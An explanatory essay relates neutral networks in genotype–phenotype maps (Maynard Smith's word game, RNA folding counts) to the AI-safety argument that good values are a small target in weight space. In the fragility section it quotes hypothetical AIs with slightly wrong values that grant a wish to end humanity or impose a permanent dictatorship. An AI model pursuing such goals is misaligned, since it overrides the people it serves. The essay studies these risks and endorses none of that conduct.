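# Neutral networks in genotype–phenotype maps and the size of a target in parameter space

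## Genotypes, phenotypes and four measures of a target's size

A genotype is an inherited specification, such as the sequence of letters in a strand of DNA or RNA. A phenotype is what the specification produces, such as the shape a molecule folds into, the colour of a coat or a pattern of active genes. A genotype–phenotype map assigns a phenotype to every genotype. The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the words "genotype" and "phenotype" in 1909, but Dietrich and DiMarco (2026) explain in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* that he meant something else by them. His phenotype was a statistical average over a population of bean plants.

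Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Fruit flies of the genus *Drosophila* have three simple light receptors in a triangle on top of the head. Breeders disturbed the flies' development until a few had two receptors or fewer, then bred from those few for many generations. The resulting line had two receptors even without any disturbance, which showed that the original flies had differed genetically despite looking alike. In computer models of RNA folding, an enormous number of genotypes can produce the same shape, and single mutations link many of them.

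These findings bear on an argument by some writers on AI safety that good values are a tiny part of the values an AI could have, so training is unlikely to produce them. Biologists have closely studied cases in which a complicated outcome occupies "a great deal" of the space of possible settings. Whether the same might be true of an AI's values depends first on what that phrase means, and people use it for at least four different quantities.

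In real organisms, one genotype can give different phenotypes in different environments, and chance events inside cells add more variation. Most computer models nevertheless give each genotype exactly one phenotype, because the computation needed for anything richer grows exponentially (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020, *From genotypes to organisms*).

### Maynard Smith's word game

In 1969 the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury made a small-target argument in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, and Salisbury calculated that the possible chains outnumber, by many orders of magnitude, all the proteins that could have existed since life began. He concluded that working proteins are extremely unlikely to arise by mutation, which would leave natural selection with nothing to select.

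In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, John Maynard Smith (1970) compared protein evolution to a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate must also be a word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Words stand for working proteins, letters for amino acids, and a change of letter for a mutation. Every intermediate must be a word because selection usually eliminates a broken protein before a second mutation can repair it. For evolution to proceed, working proteins must therefore form a network that single mutations can cross, but they need not be common.

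Maynard Smith described all possible protein sequences as a "protein space", in which two sequences are neighbours if one substitution turns the first into the second. If a working protein has N neighbours, and a fraction f of them work at least as well in some environment, then working proteins form a network when fN > 1. A chain of 100 amino acids has 100 × 19 = 1,900 neighbours, but the genetic code allows a single mutation to reach only about 1,000 of them, so f has to exceed roughly 1/1,000. This threshold applies only to the neighbours of a working protein. Maynard Smith thought the fraction over the whole space was probably much lower, since a neighbour of a working protein is more likely to work than a sequence drawn at random. Working proteins could therefore be as rare as Salisbury claimed and still form a network, in which case his conclusion would not follow.

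Passing the threshold does not put every working protein within reach. In an earlier essay, *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), Maynard Smith noted that ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE form an island with no way on or off. An editor's note to that essay estimates the fraction p of working proteins that remain inaccessible:

p = exp[(p − 1)fN]

A protein is out of reach only if all its working neighbours are too. With two working neighbours on average, p is about 0.2. This figure is only an illustration, because the formula treats the neighbours as independent, which Maynard Smith had good reason to doubt for real proteins.

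### A map small enough to print

A lamp with three switches can serve as an example. Its genotype is a string of three binary digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and a mutation flips one digit. The eight genotypes sit at the corners of a cube, and each has three neighbours. Binary strings of length L form a cube in L dimensions, and the general name for such a graph of sequences is Hamming space (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). The lamp is dark with no switch on, dim with one, and bright with two or three.

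| Phenotype | Genotypes | Count | Share, if all eight are equally likely | Connected pieces | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 000 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dim | 001, 010, 100 | 3 | 3/8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bright | 011, 101, 110, 111 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The genotypes that produce one phenotype are its neutral set. Linking every two that are one mutation apart turns the set into a neutral network, and each connected piece of the network is a neutral component. The bright network has a single component, because 111 is one flip away from each of the other three genotypes. The dim network has three components of one genotype each. For example, 001 and 010 are not connected, because they differ in two digits and neither of the genotypes between them is dim.

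"Neutral network" has two meanings. *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2015) uses it for a single connected piece of the set of genotypes that share a phenotype, while *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the whole set, connected or not. The wider sense is handier for asking whether the set is split into disconnected pieces.

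Robustness is the fraction of single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. Genotype 111 has a robustness of 1, because every flip leaves two switches on. Genotype 011 has a robustness of 1/3, because only the flip to 111 keeps the lamp bright. The average over the four bright genotypes is 1/2. Evolvability is the number of different phenotypes one mutation away from a neutral set or component. Dim has an evolvability of 2, because dark and bright are both one mutation away. Bright has an evolvability of 1, because only dim is.

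Navigability also depends on how the phenotypes rank by fitness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen genotype can reach the fittest phenotype by a path on which fitness never falls. If bright is best, dark second and dim worst, the three dim genotypes can step directly to bright, and the bright ones are already there, but 000 is stuck because all its neighbours are dim. Navigability is therefore 7/8. If dark and dim swap ranks, it rises to 1. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed way of measuring navigability, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.

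### Count, share, connectedness and reach

Count is the number of genotypes in a neutral set. It is probably the least informative of the four measures, though the easiest to be impressed by. Adding a fourth switch to the lamp and leaving it unwired doubles every count but doesn't change any share. Long genotypes routinely produce enormous counts.

Share is the fraction of the whole space that a set takes up under a stated way of sampling the space. Changing the sampling can reverse the order of the phenotypes by share, even though the map and the counts stay the same. If a fair coin decides each switch, bright has a share of 1/2 and dark has 1/8. If each switch is on only one time in ten, dark has a share of 0.9³, or 73%, and bright has 2.8%.

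As genotypes get longer, a target's count can also rise while its share falls. In *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, Smerlak (2021) played Maynard Smith's game by computer with a large list of English words. The list has 2,403 four-letter words and 10,926 seven-letter words, so the count more than quadruples. But the number of possible strings grows from 456,976 to about 8 billion, so the share of strings that are words falls by a factor of nearly 4,000, from about one in 190 to about one in 735,000.

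Connectedness is how much of a neutral set lies in one piece. The dim lamp has three times as many genotypes as the dark one, but its largest component is no larger. In Smerlak's word lists, the largest component holds 94% of the four-letter words but only 19% of the seven-letter ones. A population that changes by single mutations can explore the component it starts in but may never reach the rest of the set. Greenbury and colleagues give this as their reason for using "neutral network" more narrowly.

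Reach is the probability that a given search, from a given starting point, arrives at the target. Suppose the lamp starts at 000 and selection discards every dim genotype. The reach of bright is then zero, even though bright has the largest count, the largest share under fair coins and the largest component on the map. If the search starts at 101, the reach is one, because 101 is already bright.

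A population may fail to reach a target even when a viable path leads to it. Smerlak simulated populations of 1,000 words over 10,000 generations, with a 10% chance of mutation per word per generation. GENE almost always evolved from WORD, but ARTS rarely evolved from OPUS, even though a chain of four single-letter changes joins the two words and both belong to the largest component. The words on that chain have few neighbours, so their mutants are mostly nonsense and die out, while words in the well-connected core leave more surviving descendants. Once the population has moved into the core, ARTS is unreachable in practice. In repeated runs, populations of 100 words were more likely than populations of 1,000 to produce ARTS at least once.

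The same simulations show that share depends on how genotypes are sampled, and evolution seldom samples them uniformly. At equilibrium, 420 words hold 90% of the probability. Counting each four-letter word once therefore gives a quite different size for a group of words than measuring how much time an evolving population spends in it.

### Shares in bits, and the choice of coordinates

Very small shares are easier to handle in bits, where the number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share. A share of 1/2 is 1 bit, a share of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits, and each further bit halves the target. The share for the four-letter words is 7.6 bits, and for the seven-letter words it is 19.5. Because the shares of independent requirements multiply, their bits add. For example, if one setting in eight meets the first requirement and, independently, one in four meets the second, the share that meets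 both is 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

Wong and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, apply this measure to molecules under the name "functional information". They take the fraction of configurations that perform a function to at least a specified degree, and convert it to bits. A stricter standard usually gives more bits. A bright lamp has 1 bit of functional information, while a lamp with all three switches on has 3. Their formula for sequences assumes that every sequence is equally probable, and the result depends on this assumption. If each switch is on one time in ten, the bright lamp has 5.2 bits instead of 1.

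The obvious default for strings of letters is to count every string once, but continuous quantities have no such default. If a knob runs from 0.001 to 1 and the target covers settings from 0.001 to 0.01, the target takes up 0.9% of the range on a linear scale, or 6.8 bits. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten gets equal room, the same target takes up a third of the range, or 1.6 bits.

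In general, if v is a new coordinate for an old one w, probability densities convert by the rule

q(v) = p(w) · |dw/dv|

and a density that is flat in w is flat in v only if the slope dw/dv is constant. The discrepancy compounds with dimension. A thousand independent knobs of this kind, each with the same target, would cost about 6,800 bits on one scale and 1,600 on the other. Neither figure is correct until someone says how the settings come about. A claim that a region of a continuous space is "tiny" is therefore incomplete without a sampling rule.

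### Weights as a genotype

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next units. A large language model has billions of weights, and one complete setting of them is a single point in a space with billions of dimensions. Training starts from a random point. A program runs the network on examples, computes a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad, and works out the gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little way downhill:

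w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the full list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is a small step size. For example, with a single weight starting at 0, a loss of (w − 3)² and η = 0.1, the slope is −6, so the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The second step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Repeating this update is called gradient descent. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the path is noisy.

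A neural network's weights can be treated as a genotype and its behaviour as the phenotype. One experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) uses small models' weights as a genome that mutates from one generation to the next. The parameter–function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. The comparison with evolution is limited because mutations arise regardless of whether they help and selection sorts them afterwards, whereas a gradient step changes all the weights at once in a direction that lowers the loss. But both processes move by small changes from a starting point, so it matters in both what can be reached from there.

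The small-target argument starts from the range of possible values, which correspond to phenotypes, but training moves through weights, which correspond to genotypes. A target's share of the phenotypes can be very different from its share of the genotypes. A bright lamp, for example, is one of three phenotypes but takes up half the genotypes. Good values might likewise be one possibility among a vast number and still occupy a large, connected region of weight space, or they might occupy almost none of it. Applying the biology to AI means asking which of these is closer to the truth, and whether training would reach good values from where it starts.

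## The case that human values are a small target

The best-known small-target argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who set it out in essays of 2008 and 2009. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took up parts of it again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. After the first reviews of the book, Joe Rogero defended the argument in a sequence of short essays, *Against Muddling Through*, beginning with one on why good is a smaller target than smart. Pieced together from these texts, the argument has five steps:

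1. Human values have many parts, and most of the parts do not reduce to one another.
2. The shortest complete description of human values is therefore long.
3. Losing a single part can ruin the outcome.
4. The values that lead to a good outcome are therefore a tiny share of all possible values.
5. Hitting so small a target takes a matching amount of selection or information, and a process that doesn't supply it will miss.

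Steps 1 and 2 are about description length, step 3 is about how much error a description can tolerate, step 4 is about share, and step 5 is about difficulty. Step 4 needs the extra assumption that things with long descriptions take up small shares. Rogero goes straight from length to difficulty and presents that link as likely rather than proved.

### Many parts, one long description

Description length here means algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing in full. A very short program can produce a million letters alternating between A and B, but a random jumble of a million letters almost never has a program much shorter than the jumble itself.

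In *Complexity of value*, an article for the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky and other editors (2016) start from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. One of these often leads to another, as when a little more freedom makes someone happier. But a powerful agent that wanted only happiness would have no use for freedom, because it could get more happiness by creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

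The editors also imagine someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a perfect simulation. The person refuses each one for a reason that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier refusals. For instance, the person wants relationships to be real, and then has to explain what makes a relationship good.

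Perhaps some principle would compress all this, but past attempts to find one have failed. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. Few people would want a world that maximised either. Arbital also argues that most strings do not compress, since fewer than one in 10²⁴ of all 1,000-byte strings have a description of 990 bytes or less. This is weaker evidence and doesn't settle much, because it applies to strings drawn at random, and human values came out of evolution and history.

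How long a description of human values must be depends largely on whether it can refer to people. The Arbital claim is about an AI that has to be complete as it stands, without consulting humans further. An instruction like "find out what these people want and do that" can be short because the detail is in the people, not the instruction. In a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that loading human preferences into an AI is no harder than getting it to adopt an indirect goal like this. They think that is still very hard, because the AI would need the right notion of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do, and they consider today's training methods too coarse to produce it. But the indirect goal does remove the difficulty in steps 1 and 2, which comes from the sheer number of human preferences,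 and leaves a claim about how precisely anyone can aim the training.

### Fragility

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom might replay one highly optimised experience forever. Another might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, and feel it constantly without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. He wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters," but added, "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He claimed only that more than one part is indispensable.

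LessWrong's wiki entry *Complexity of value* compares human values to a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person 90% similar to their friend. The Arbital editors imagine mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. They think the value would fall off quickly, so an AI with 950 of the bytes correct might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%.

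In the vocabulary of genotype–phenotype maps, the specification is a genotype, a good future is a phenotype, and fragility is low robustness. Even if robustness were much higher, only a tiny share of specifications would be good. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 bytes could take any value without harm. The other 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, would still have to be exactly right, so the share of good specifications would be 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹²⁰⁴. Yet there would be 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ good specifications, and half of all single-byte changes to any of them would do no harm. These harmless changes would link all the good specifications into one connected network, as with Maynard Smith's proteins.

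The 1,000 bytes are also a written specification, and nobody writes one for a neural network. If a network has values, they depend on its weights, and a small change to the weights need not remove any particular value. The fragility of a written specification therefore doesn't show how robust good behaviour is to changes in weights.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's values to be wrong in much larger ways than lacking a preference for novelty. Engineers skilled enough to get everything else right, they write, would almost surely be able to stop the AI before it acted on an unfinished set of values. Suppose an AI acquires a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of other preferences. It might grant every wish, including one for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, count nematodes as people and build a paradise for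 them, or move everyone into a simulation where the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and argue that very few ways of caring a little about humans lead to a future humans would like.

All these examples involve an AI powerful enough to get exactly what it wants. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but worries less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He agrees that even minor flaws can be a problem in an AI whose long-term goals are "optimized extremely hard", but doesn't think anyone needs to build such an AI. If he is right, step 3 holds for some designs and is much weaker for others.

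### A map of possible minds

*The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) pictures the space of possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. An ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than humans but are still recognisably people. A wider region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds everything else, including AIs that are less alike than a human and a petunia. If a mind's specification can run to a trillion bits, there are about two to the trillionth power possible minds, and any statement about all of them has that many chances to be false.

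The diagram has no scale, so the dot's small size doesn't show what share of the space it represents. Calculating that share requires a sampling rule, and under one such rule, step 4 does follow from step 2. If a fair coin flip decides each bit of a 1,000-byte specification, any particular specification has a share of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and longer specifications have smaller shares.

Under other rules, a target with a long description can still fill a large share of the space. A music box, for example, plays the same long tune however far its owner winds it. The tune fills the whole space of windings because the information is in the cylinder. Something similar could hold for an AI, whose training data contain a great deal of information about what humans value. A coin-flip draw over specifications leaves all of that information out. Researchers have to measure how closely description length and share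 of the space are related in a real map.

### Why Rogero thinks smart is the easier target

Rogero uses "smart" to mean able to steer the future towards a chosen outcome. The general recipe can be stated in one sentence: search the possible actions for the ones that should maximise some quantity X, and take them. Rogero attributes the enormous complexity of human brains and large language models to what it takes to run a simple algorithm well in a messy world. Human values, by contrast, are a tangle of conflicting drives, and Rogero would be astonished if they fit into a handful of pages.

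Complicated things turn up all the time. Rogero's answer is that it is easy to get some complicated thing and hard to get a particular one. Almost every shuffle of a deck of cards gives an order with no short description, but the chance of getting an order named beforehand is about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so specifying that order takes about 226 bits. By the same reasoning, training could easily give an AI complicated values, but they would be very unlikely to match its makers' values unless something in the training conveyed the details of those values.

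Part of Rogero's comparison follows from logic. The recipe for competence leaves X blank, and every mind that is both competent and good is also competent, so the target "competent and good" cannot be larger than the target "competent". Whether it is much smaller is harder to say. A short recipe does not guarantee a working mind, since trying every possible action is easy to describe but impossible to carry out. If a mind needs a lot of knowledge about chemistry, language and people before it can do anything useful, then "smart" may have a long description too. Rogero also remarks that many different mechanisms could implement intelligence. This concerns the number of genotypes, and good values might also have many implementations.

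Arbital's version of the contrast seems stronger because it doesn't depend on comparing two lengths that nobody can measure. Finding the truth has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence". Natural selection favoured humans who could find fruit and spot venomous snakes, and the same abilities later allowed humans to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that learns the right answers to moral problems A, B and C may still fail on a very different problem D, even if its factual reasoning carries over.

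Rogero lists several places where a reader might disagree. Algorithmic complexity may not constrain machine learning in the way the argument requires. Real-world competence may be harder to compress than human values. Some readers may find "good" too vague, or prefer to aim for obedience or for corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction. Rogero expects the claim to hold for those aims too, and regardless of whose values the AI is supposed to have. Rogero does not rest much on the size of the target, and thinks it matters more how hard goodness is to achieve in practice. The next essay in the sequence takes up that question, along with the philosopher William MacAskill's objection that people aim at a target even though most directions miss it.

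### Random draws and lucky accidents

Step 4 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an AI's goals are a random draw from all possible goals, so the probability of getting good goals equals their share of the total. The weak reading, which requires no assumption about how training picks goals, is only that nobody hits a target with a long description by accident, because something has to supply the details.

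Yudkowsky's measure of selection fits the weak form. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he counted the outcomes at least as good as the one a process achieved and compared that count with the number of all possible outcomes. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of selection. Random choice is only the baseline, so a small share of good outcomes shows how much selection success would take but not whether a particular process can provide it.

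A thousand bytes need not be too much to learn, since that is about half a page of plain text and language models train on trillions of words. Arbital's editors worry that the examples may never include the distinctions needed to determine every byte, and that 50 ambiguous bytes could be enough to ruin the result.

Some of the wording suggests random draws, but an outcome can be hard to foresee without being drawn at random. In 2009 Yudkowsky described what "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would do. AI Frontiers' summary of the book describes an AI's inner preferences as seeming "quite random" and as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail, although the tail had causes.

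These writers reject the strong form when they address the point directly. Yudkowsky says the moral of his essay on mind design space is "to resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space". The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is also a claim about what is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says it "just asserts that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips", and the same space contains nice ones. In *Orthogonality*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that any method of growing AIs "will make some preferences easier to instill and other preferences harder". They call the right kind of caring "a small, narrow target" but add: "We're not saying that the target literally can't be hit."

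Yudkowsky and Soares argue from how training works rather than from a random draw. They think gradient descent makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences especially easy to instil. *Human Values Are Contingent* traces human kindness to early humans' use of their own brains as a template for predicting other people. In simulating what others felt, early humans came to feel it themselves, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI starts without a humanlike brain to reuse, so it has to learn about humans from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is far less likely to arise spontaneously in an AI. Even so, they expect that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries could make the problem more solvable.

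Their view is about which weights training can reach, and it could be true even if good values filled a large region of weight space.

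## The case from RNA folding that one outcome can have a vast number of genotypes

Biologists have measured neutral sets most thoroughly in RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of units, written A, C, G and U. Cells and viruses copy this sequence, which is the molecule's genotype. The chain also folds into a shape that much of its function depends on, and this shape is its phenotype. A computer can quickly predict the shape fairly well from the sequence, so researchers can count the sequences that produce a given shape, at least for short chains.

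### How a sequence gets its structure

The chain folds because some letters bind to each other: G to C, A to U and, more weakly, G to U. A secondary structure lists which positions pair up and leaves out where the atoms sit in three dimensions. Researchers write it with brackets for paired letters and dots for unpaired ones, so `(((....)))..` is a hairpin with a stem of three pairs, a loop of four letters and a loose tail of two. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues give the usual rules in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes* (2011): a letter pairs with at most one other, a hairpin loop has at least three letters, and pairs may not cross.

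The sequence GGCAAAAGCCAA can form this hairpin. Changing any of its As leaves the three pairs in place. Changing the last C to U turns a G–C pair into a G–U pair, which still holds, but changing the first G to A puts an A opposite a C, and those two do not bind. Each of the three pairs can be any of six combinations, and each of the six unpaired letters can be any of four, so 6³ × 4⁶ = 884,736 sequences can form the hairpin.

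Most of these sequences can form other structures too, so the model assigns each sequence the structure with the lowest free energy. Stacked pairs lower the free energy and loops raise it. If no structure has a lower free energy than the open chain, the sequence counts as unfolded. Under this rule, 218,567 sequences fold into the hairpin, about a quarter of those that can form it.

The predictions are imperfect. *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution of non-coding RNA* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2018) cites a test in which a closely related method found about 73% of the base pairs in known RNAs. Errors in predicting individual sequences probably matter little for counting genotypes. *Shaping Space* (Fontana and Schuster, 1998) reports that the overall pattern stayed the same under different energy values, and even under a rule that simply maximised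 the number of base pairs.

### Folding every sequence

Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994), in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, studied this map by folding large samples of sequences and by searching for sequences that fold into a given structure. They found far more sequences than structures, with a few common structures and many rare ones. Sequences with the same structure were scattered throughout sequence space, and extensive neutral networks ran through it. They concluded that evolution could find a particular structure much more easily than people had expected.

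Samples can miss rare structures, so Grüner, Giegerich and colleagues (1996), in *Analysis of RNA sequence structure maps by exhaustive enumeration .2*, folded every sequence of up to 30 letters made only of G and C, or only of A and U. Each two-letter alphabet gives about a billion sequences of length 30. Fontana and Schuster call a structure common if more sequences fold into it than into the average structure, and they report that more than 93% of the GC sequences of length 30 fold into common structures.

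With all four letters, Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008), in *The Ascent of the Abundant*, folded every sequence of lengths 12 to 18. The number of structures rose from 59 to 3,211, nearly doubling with each added letter. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, provided the enumeration for length 20. Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2014), in *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, give these totals:

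| Length | Sequences | Structures | Structures that hold 95% of folded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 57 | 47% |
| 15 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 431 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 11,218 | 10% |

The number of structures varies a little between studies, even for the same length.

These totals leave out the unfolded sequences, which are numerous in short chains. At length 12 they make up 85% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences. The other 2,451,912 sequences fold into 57 structures, so the average neutral set has about 43,000 sequences. Including the unfolded sequences would raise that average to 294,000. The hairpin above has the largest set, and the smallest set has 54 sequences. Nineteen structures have larger sets than average, and together these sets contain 83% of the folded sequences.

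At length 20, about 33% of sequences stay unfolded, which leaves roughly 7.4 × 10¹¹. The common tenth of the structures, about 1,120 of them, share 95% of these:

0.95 × 7.4 × 10¹¹ / 1,120 ≈ 6 × 10⁸ sequences each

The other 10,100 or so share the remaining 5%:

0.05 × 7.4 × 10¹¹ / 10,100 ≈ 4 × 10⁶ sequences each

An average common structure therefore has about 170 times as many sequences as an average rare one, but the rare one still has millions. Some summaries, including *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* (Greenbury and Ahnert, 2015), describe the 95% as a fraction of all genotypes, but it excludes unfolded sequences. With those included in the total, the fraction is about 64%.

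### A count of 10³⁴ and a share of 10⁻²⁶

As RNA length increases from 12 to 20 nucleotides, the average neutral set grows about 1,500-fold, from 43,000 sequences to 66 million, while its share of all sequences falls about 43-fold, from 0.26% to 0.006%. In longer chains, the average set is much larger still and makes up a much smaller share.

There are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of length 100, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, far too many to fold. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, put the number of structures at roughly 1.8 to the power of the length, which here comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁵. Hardly any sequences of this length stay unfolded, so the average neutral set has

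4¹⁰⁰ / 1.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10³⁴ sequences

and its share of the space is

1 / 1.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁶

or about 85 bits. Someone who had drawn a million random sequences every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1% chance of hitting such a structure even once.

The size of a neutral set and its share of all sequences both depend on how many letters each position allows. Manrubia and Cuesta (2017), in *Distribution of genotype network sizes in sequence-to-structure genotype-phenotype maps*, use the term "versatility" for the average number of different letters that can occupy a position without changing the structure. Unpaired positions are usually more versatile than paired ones. A chain of 100 letters would have a neutral set of 5 × 10³⁴ sequences if every position allowed about 2.2 of the four letters. The set's size is roughly 2.2¹⁰⁰, which is enormous, but its share of all sequences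 is roughly (2.2/4)¹⁰⁰, which is tiny. Each additional position therefore makes the average set about 2.2 times larger and its share about 1.8 times smaller.

A vast number of genotypes therefore doesn't refute the small-target argument. Even if 10³⁴ settings of a network's weights, or far more, corresponded to good values, a random draw might still have no realistic chance of producing one of them.

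The average is also a poor guide to individual structures, because a few enormous sets pull it up. Dingle and colleagues fitted formulas to samples of sequences up to length 100, and their formulas give very different sizes depending on how one picks a structure:

| Structure of length 100 | Sequences, roughly | Share, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pick from a list of all structures | 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
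| Average over all structures | 5 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Typical result of folding a random sequence | 10⁴¹ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Largest neutral set | 10⁵¹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Even the largest set fills only about a billionth of the space. Their formula for the number of structures differs slightly from Mohanty and colleagues' rule. It would make the average set about 70 times larger, at about 3 × 10³⁶ genotypes, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ of the space. That increase is small compared with the gap between these counts and shares.

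### Common structures lie near every sequence

The distance to the nearest sequence with a useful structure matters to an evolving population. Schuster and colleagues found that, from any starting sequence, every common structure is far fewer mutations away than the chain has letters. Biologists call this shape-space covering. Fontana and Schuster put the distance at 15 mutations for a chain of 100 letters.

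Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. About 4 × 10²⁴ sequences lie within 15 mutations of any sequence of length 100. They make up about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ of the space, but folding a random sequence typically gives a structure shared by about 10⁻¹⁹ of all sequences. If the sequences for that structure are spread evenly, several hundred thousand of them lie within 15 mutations of any starting point. A structure picked at random from the list of all structures typically has a share of about 10⁻³⁰, and the chance that even one of its sequences lies that close is a few in a million. Shape-space covering therefore applies to common structures, which are a minority of all structures.

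Greenbury and colleagues tested covering directly at length 12. They started from sequences that fold into each structure and counted how many other structures appeared as they allowed more mutations. Nearly all the structures appeared within six mutations. This is weaker evidence than the figure for length 100, because six mutations change half the chain, and about 5% of all sequences lie that close to any given one.

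A neutral network comes even closer to other structures than a single sequence does, because a population can start from anywhere on the network. Fontana and Schuster examined the cloverleaf structure of transfer RNA, a molecule of 76 letters that helps cells build proteins. They took 5,051 sequences that fold into the cloverleaf and folded all 1,151,628 of their single-letter mutants. They compared the results by coarse shape, which records how stems and loops connect but ignores their sizes. They also folded 11,000 random sequences, which produced 1,578 coarse shapes. About 90% of those shapes also appeared among the mutants. For four other structures of the same length, with about half as many mutants, the overlap was between 73% and 82%.

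Fontana and Schuster suspected that, at this coarse level, every common shape borders every other. They did not expect this to hold for detailed secondary structures, and a complete enumeration of GC sequences of length 25 showed that it does not. A distance of 15 mutations is only the number of letters that differ between two sequences, and the sequences in between must also work, as every step in Maynard Smith's word game must be a word.

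### How large the neutral sets of natural RNAs are

The structures that organisms use could in principle be exceptions, with small neutral sets that evolution found only after a long search. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, developed a way to check this for chains too long to enumerate. Drawing random sequences and waiting for one with the right structure would take far too long, so they broke the problem into easier steps. Let V(d) be the number of sequences whose structure differs from the target by at most d base pairs. The number they wanted is V(0), and if m is the largest possible difference, V(m) is the whole space, 4ᴸ for chains of length L. Then

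V(0) = V(0)/V(1) × V(1)/V(2) × … × V(m−1)/V(m) × 4ᴸ

Each ratio is large enough to estimate from a random walk among the sequences in the larger set. For instance, three ratios of 1/100 multiply to one in a million, but each needs only a few thousand samples. The walks also swap sequences with one another so that they reach every part of a neutral set that is in several pieces. Jörg and colleagues avoided the existing program for inverse folding because they found it picks sequences near the edge of a neutral set too often. They checked their estimates against the exact sizes for sequences of length 12.

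They then applied the method to 82 natural RNAs of 30 to 50 letters. Among the 38 of length 50, the median neutral set had 9.1 × 10²¹ sequences, which is only 7.2 × 10⁻⁹ of all sequences of that length. Even so, only about one structure in 26,000 had a larger set than the median natural one.

That comparison counts every possible structure equally, however few sequences fold into it. Jörg and colleagues also compared the natural RNAs with the structures of random sequences of length 50, whose median neutral set contained 3.6 × 10²¹ sequences. The natural RNAs had neutral sets about two and a half times larger, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

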